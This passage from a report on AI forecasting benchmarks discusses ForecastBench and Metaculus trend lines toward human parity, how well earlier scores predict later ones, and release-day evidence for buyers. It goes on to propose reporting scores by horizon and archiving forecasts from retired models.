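Bastani and colleagues fitted the October line to models with basic prompts and no access to news, and warned that this probably underestimated what AI could do. ForecastBench began accepting outside systems the same month. By July, its leading entries were specialized systems that search the web, unlike the models behind the October line, so the early arrival of parity doesn't show that the underlying models improved faster than expected.

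In March, Kučinskas and colleagues found that switching between the Brier score and the Brier Index was enough to move the projected date by two months. The trend can't be straight on both scales, because if the Brier score falls in a straight line, the Brier Index rises along a curve. They had no strong evidence for preferring either scale, and their intervals measured uncertainty about the line's position but not about whether progress would follow a line.

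Metaculus (2026) based its projections on models that all receive the same prompt. In July, Astral Codex Ten extended that trend line and added nine months of progress to account for specialized software, using Metaculus' own estimate of how much such software helps. This put the best AI systems at about 31 points and the professionals at 36. At a gain of 0.9 points a month, AI would catch up in about six months, around January 2027. The near-tie in the summer tournament suggests that the January date was about right or slightly too late. Several people in the field had told Astral Codex Ten that nine months was too low.

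#### Trends and individual models

A trend in the best scores does not reliably predict how any one new model will score. Metaculus' leaderboard page, *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, listed o3 at 14.47 points and GPT-5.2 at 13.38 in a version from around early 2026 (higher is better, both at high reasoning effort). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 almost eight months after o3. On the trend of 0.9 points a month, GPT-5.2 should have scored about seven points higher than o3, but it scored about one point lower. GPT-5.2 was new and may have had few resolved questions, so luck could explain part of the difference.

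The trend line goes through only record-setting models, and many new models don't set a record. Someone who assumes the latest release is on the line will therefore usually overestimate it.

#### Beyond human level

The trend also can't stay linear for long. At ForecastBench's October rate of 0.016 Brier points a year, a forecaster would go from the superforecasters' 0.081 to a perfect score in about five years, which is impossible because some events are unpredictable. It is unclear how soon progress will slow. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because human accuracy is already near the limit. Astral Codex Ten expects the next two years to settle the matter.

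De Neufville, who works with Preseen, thinks current systems can improve. In August, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* listed faults such as failing to read some web pages that people can read and sometimes misapplying probability. Developers can probably fix some of these, but nobody knows how much that would improve accuracy.

### Predicting later scores from earlier ones

Once a model has a record, evaluators must decide how much weight to give its older results. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested 19 open models on 12 datasets of dated questions, such as classifying patents by year. They asked which earlier results best predicted each model's accuracy in the next period.

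Predicting from the latest year's result gave errors about a third smaller than predicting from the average of all previous years. With monthly data, using the latest month instead of the average of all previous months cut errors by about a fifth, and forecasting methods that modeled the whole history did better than using the latest month alone. On a coding benchmark, errors in predicting the next month's score more than doubled when the prediction used a result that was twelve months old instead of one month old.

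None of the 12 datasets involves predicting world events, so applying the finding to forecasting is a guess. Forecasting scores are also noisier than classification scores because the outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose the true gap between two models changes by 0.02 a year, and each two-week round provides the equivalent of 100 independent questions. The typical error in the estimated gap is then about 0.015 using only the latest round, 0.011 averaging a year of rounds, and 0.007 averaging the last three months. An evaluator should therefore favor recent rounds without relying on the latest one alone.

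Thomas and colleagues also found that predicting scores more accurately doesn't always help people choose a model. At monthly resolution, using the latest result reduced prediction errors but didn't improve the choice between models, because many of the errors affected all the models alike. If next month's questions are harder for every model, the ranking may stay the same.

The method can't help on release day, because a new model has no earlier scores. Thomas and colleagues predicted the future results of unchanged models, but did not test whether a model's scores predict its successor's.

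### What a buyer can know on release day

A company that adopts a model in its first week can judge the model's forecasting ability only from the previous model's score, a trend line, and any results the developer publishes. ForecastBench's preliminary ranking adds evidence after about ten days, and its main leaderboard after 50.

Developers publish test results in system cards, which accompany major model releases. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 includes a test called "Time series forecasting," but it is one of a group of AI research tasks that includes training a language model and writing a compiler. It measures engineering skill, not the ability to predict world events. One card is weak evidence about what other developers do, but it shows that a buyer can't assume a result labeled "forecasting" measures that ability.

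If a developer reports event forecasts for a new model, they will probably come from a backtest, unless the developer entered the model in a live benchmark weeks before release. Backtest results need careful interpretation because a new model may have learned the outcomes in training, as Liptay and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4.7.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus' review of its own analyses, examines earlier claims that models had matched human forecasters on old questions. In one, a language model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952 on 177 resolved Metaculus questions (lower is better). But the researchers had recalibrated only the model's forecasts, and without that step the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. The review also reports that an informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed, and that the search results may have contained later information.

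For most buyers, the best estimate of a new model's forecasting skill on release day is its predecessor's live score, with a wide margin on either side. The expected improvement between successive flagships is only about 0.003 Brier points, and a new model can be worse. The software around the model may matter more than the upgrade. According to Astral Codex Ten, general models are about six months behind specialized forecasting systems, or roughly three flagship releases at OpenAI's recent pace. A company that needs good forecasts now may gain more from a tested forecasting system on an older model than from a new model with no track record.

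### A better way to report scores

ForecastBench already collects and publishes forecasts at eight horizons. It could make them much more informative by reporting dataset scores separately for each horizon and continuing to score retired models. The table shows when results would arrive for a model that joined a round on 6 December 2026.

| Horizon | First results due | Best use of the score |
|---|---|---|
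| 7 and 30 days | December 2026 and January 2027 | Choosing among current models |
| 90 and 180 days | March and June 2027 | Checking the early ranking on slower questions |
| 365 days | December 2027 | Deciding whether to keep using the model, and testing whether its early scores predicted its one-year score |
| 3, 5 and 10 years | December 2029, 2031 and 2036 | Testing whether early scores predict long-range ones |

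The leaderboard should report each score with its 95% interval, the number of resolved questions and the number of separate forecast dates. If a horizon has no results yet, the leaderboard should leave it blank rather than show an estimate. Readers could then see when a new model's high rank rests on one-week forecasts. If longer questions caused three of Google DeepMind's entries to slip in spring 2026, readers would also have understood why.

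Scoring each horizon separately is less precise. After 50 days, a model has up to 1,000 resolved dataset forecasts at 7 days and 500 at 30 days. With the design effect of 2.9 used earlier, the smallest reliably detectable gap is about 0.023 at 7 days, 0.032 at 30 days, and 0.018 with all 1,500 forecasts combined. The leaderboard should therefore keep a combined score, but give each horizon a fixed weight. Otherwise the score will drift as slower questions resolve, even if the model's skill stays the same.

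Reporting scores at more horizons also gives developers more chances to advertise a lucky result. If two equally good models are compared at eight horizons and the results are independent, each has a 99.6% chance of leading at one or more of them. The evaluator should name the headline score in advance and label the others as secondary.

Separate scores by horizon work best for dataset questions, because the subjects of market questions vary with their deadlines.

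#### Keeping forecasts from retired models

A model released today can't be scored on three-year questions until long after its successors have replaced it, so nobody will use that score to choose the model. The score is useful instead for testing the assumption behind every short-horizon benchmark, that models which forecast well over weeks also forecast well over years.

Only forecasts saved at the time can provide this test. GPT-4.5 made three-year forecasts before OpenAI withdrew it. Those forecasts will resolve in 2028, and researchers can then compare their accuracy with the model's early scores. Researchers can't recreate the test with a newer model, because its training data will include the outcomes.

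To make the test convincing, the evaluator should publish a prediction of the three-year ranking as soon as the short-horizon scores are in. Once the outcomes are known, researchers can check whether that prediction beat a simple alternative, such as ranking the models by general capability. They should repeat this for each generation of models. If short-horizon scores predict three-year scores for models from 2024, 2025 and 2026, buyers will have good reason to trust the short-horizon scores of the next generation. If the relationship weakens with each generation, quick rankings are becoming a worse guide to long-range skill.

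Keeping the forecasts takes very little extra work, since the software that resolves new questions can also resolve old ones. The main risk is that a data series or the benchmark itself disappears before the forecasts come due, so copies should also be kept in an independent archive. Each record should include the exact model version, the prompt, and any market price or search results the model received. Dominus could not determine whether outside entries had copied market prices because the entries' developers do not publish this information.

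The archive should include forecasts of ranges as well as yes-or-no probabilities. Merrill and colleagues found that capable models' long-horizon forecasts could be badly wrong in ways that yes-or-no questions did not reveal. The Institute planned to add range questions, which ask for quantiles, in autumn 2026.

#### Fixed reference points

ForecastBench would also need shorter chains of comparison between models from different years. Simple programs, such as one that predicts no change and one that extends the recent trend, can answer the questions in every round at no cost. Their methods never change, and they have no training data to go out of date. They would give the difficulty adjustment a fixed but imperfect reference point, because a question that is hard to answer by extending a trend may be easy for a good forecaster.

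A small group of people answering part of every round would be better still. Metaculus gets a useful comparison each season from ten professionals and about a hundred questions. Good Judgment wants a standing competition in which people and AI systems update their forecasts on an open dashboard. Decision-makers would nominate the questions, which would cover several horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and would benefit from the publicity, but its proposal would also keep the human baseline current. If the group answered questions at all eight horizons, its forecasts would also join the archive, and by 2029 researchers could compare people and AI on three-year questions without extrapolating.
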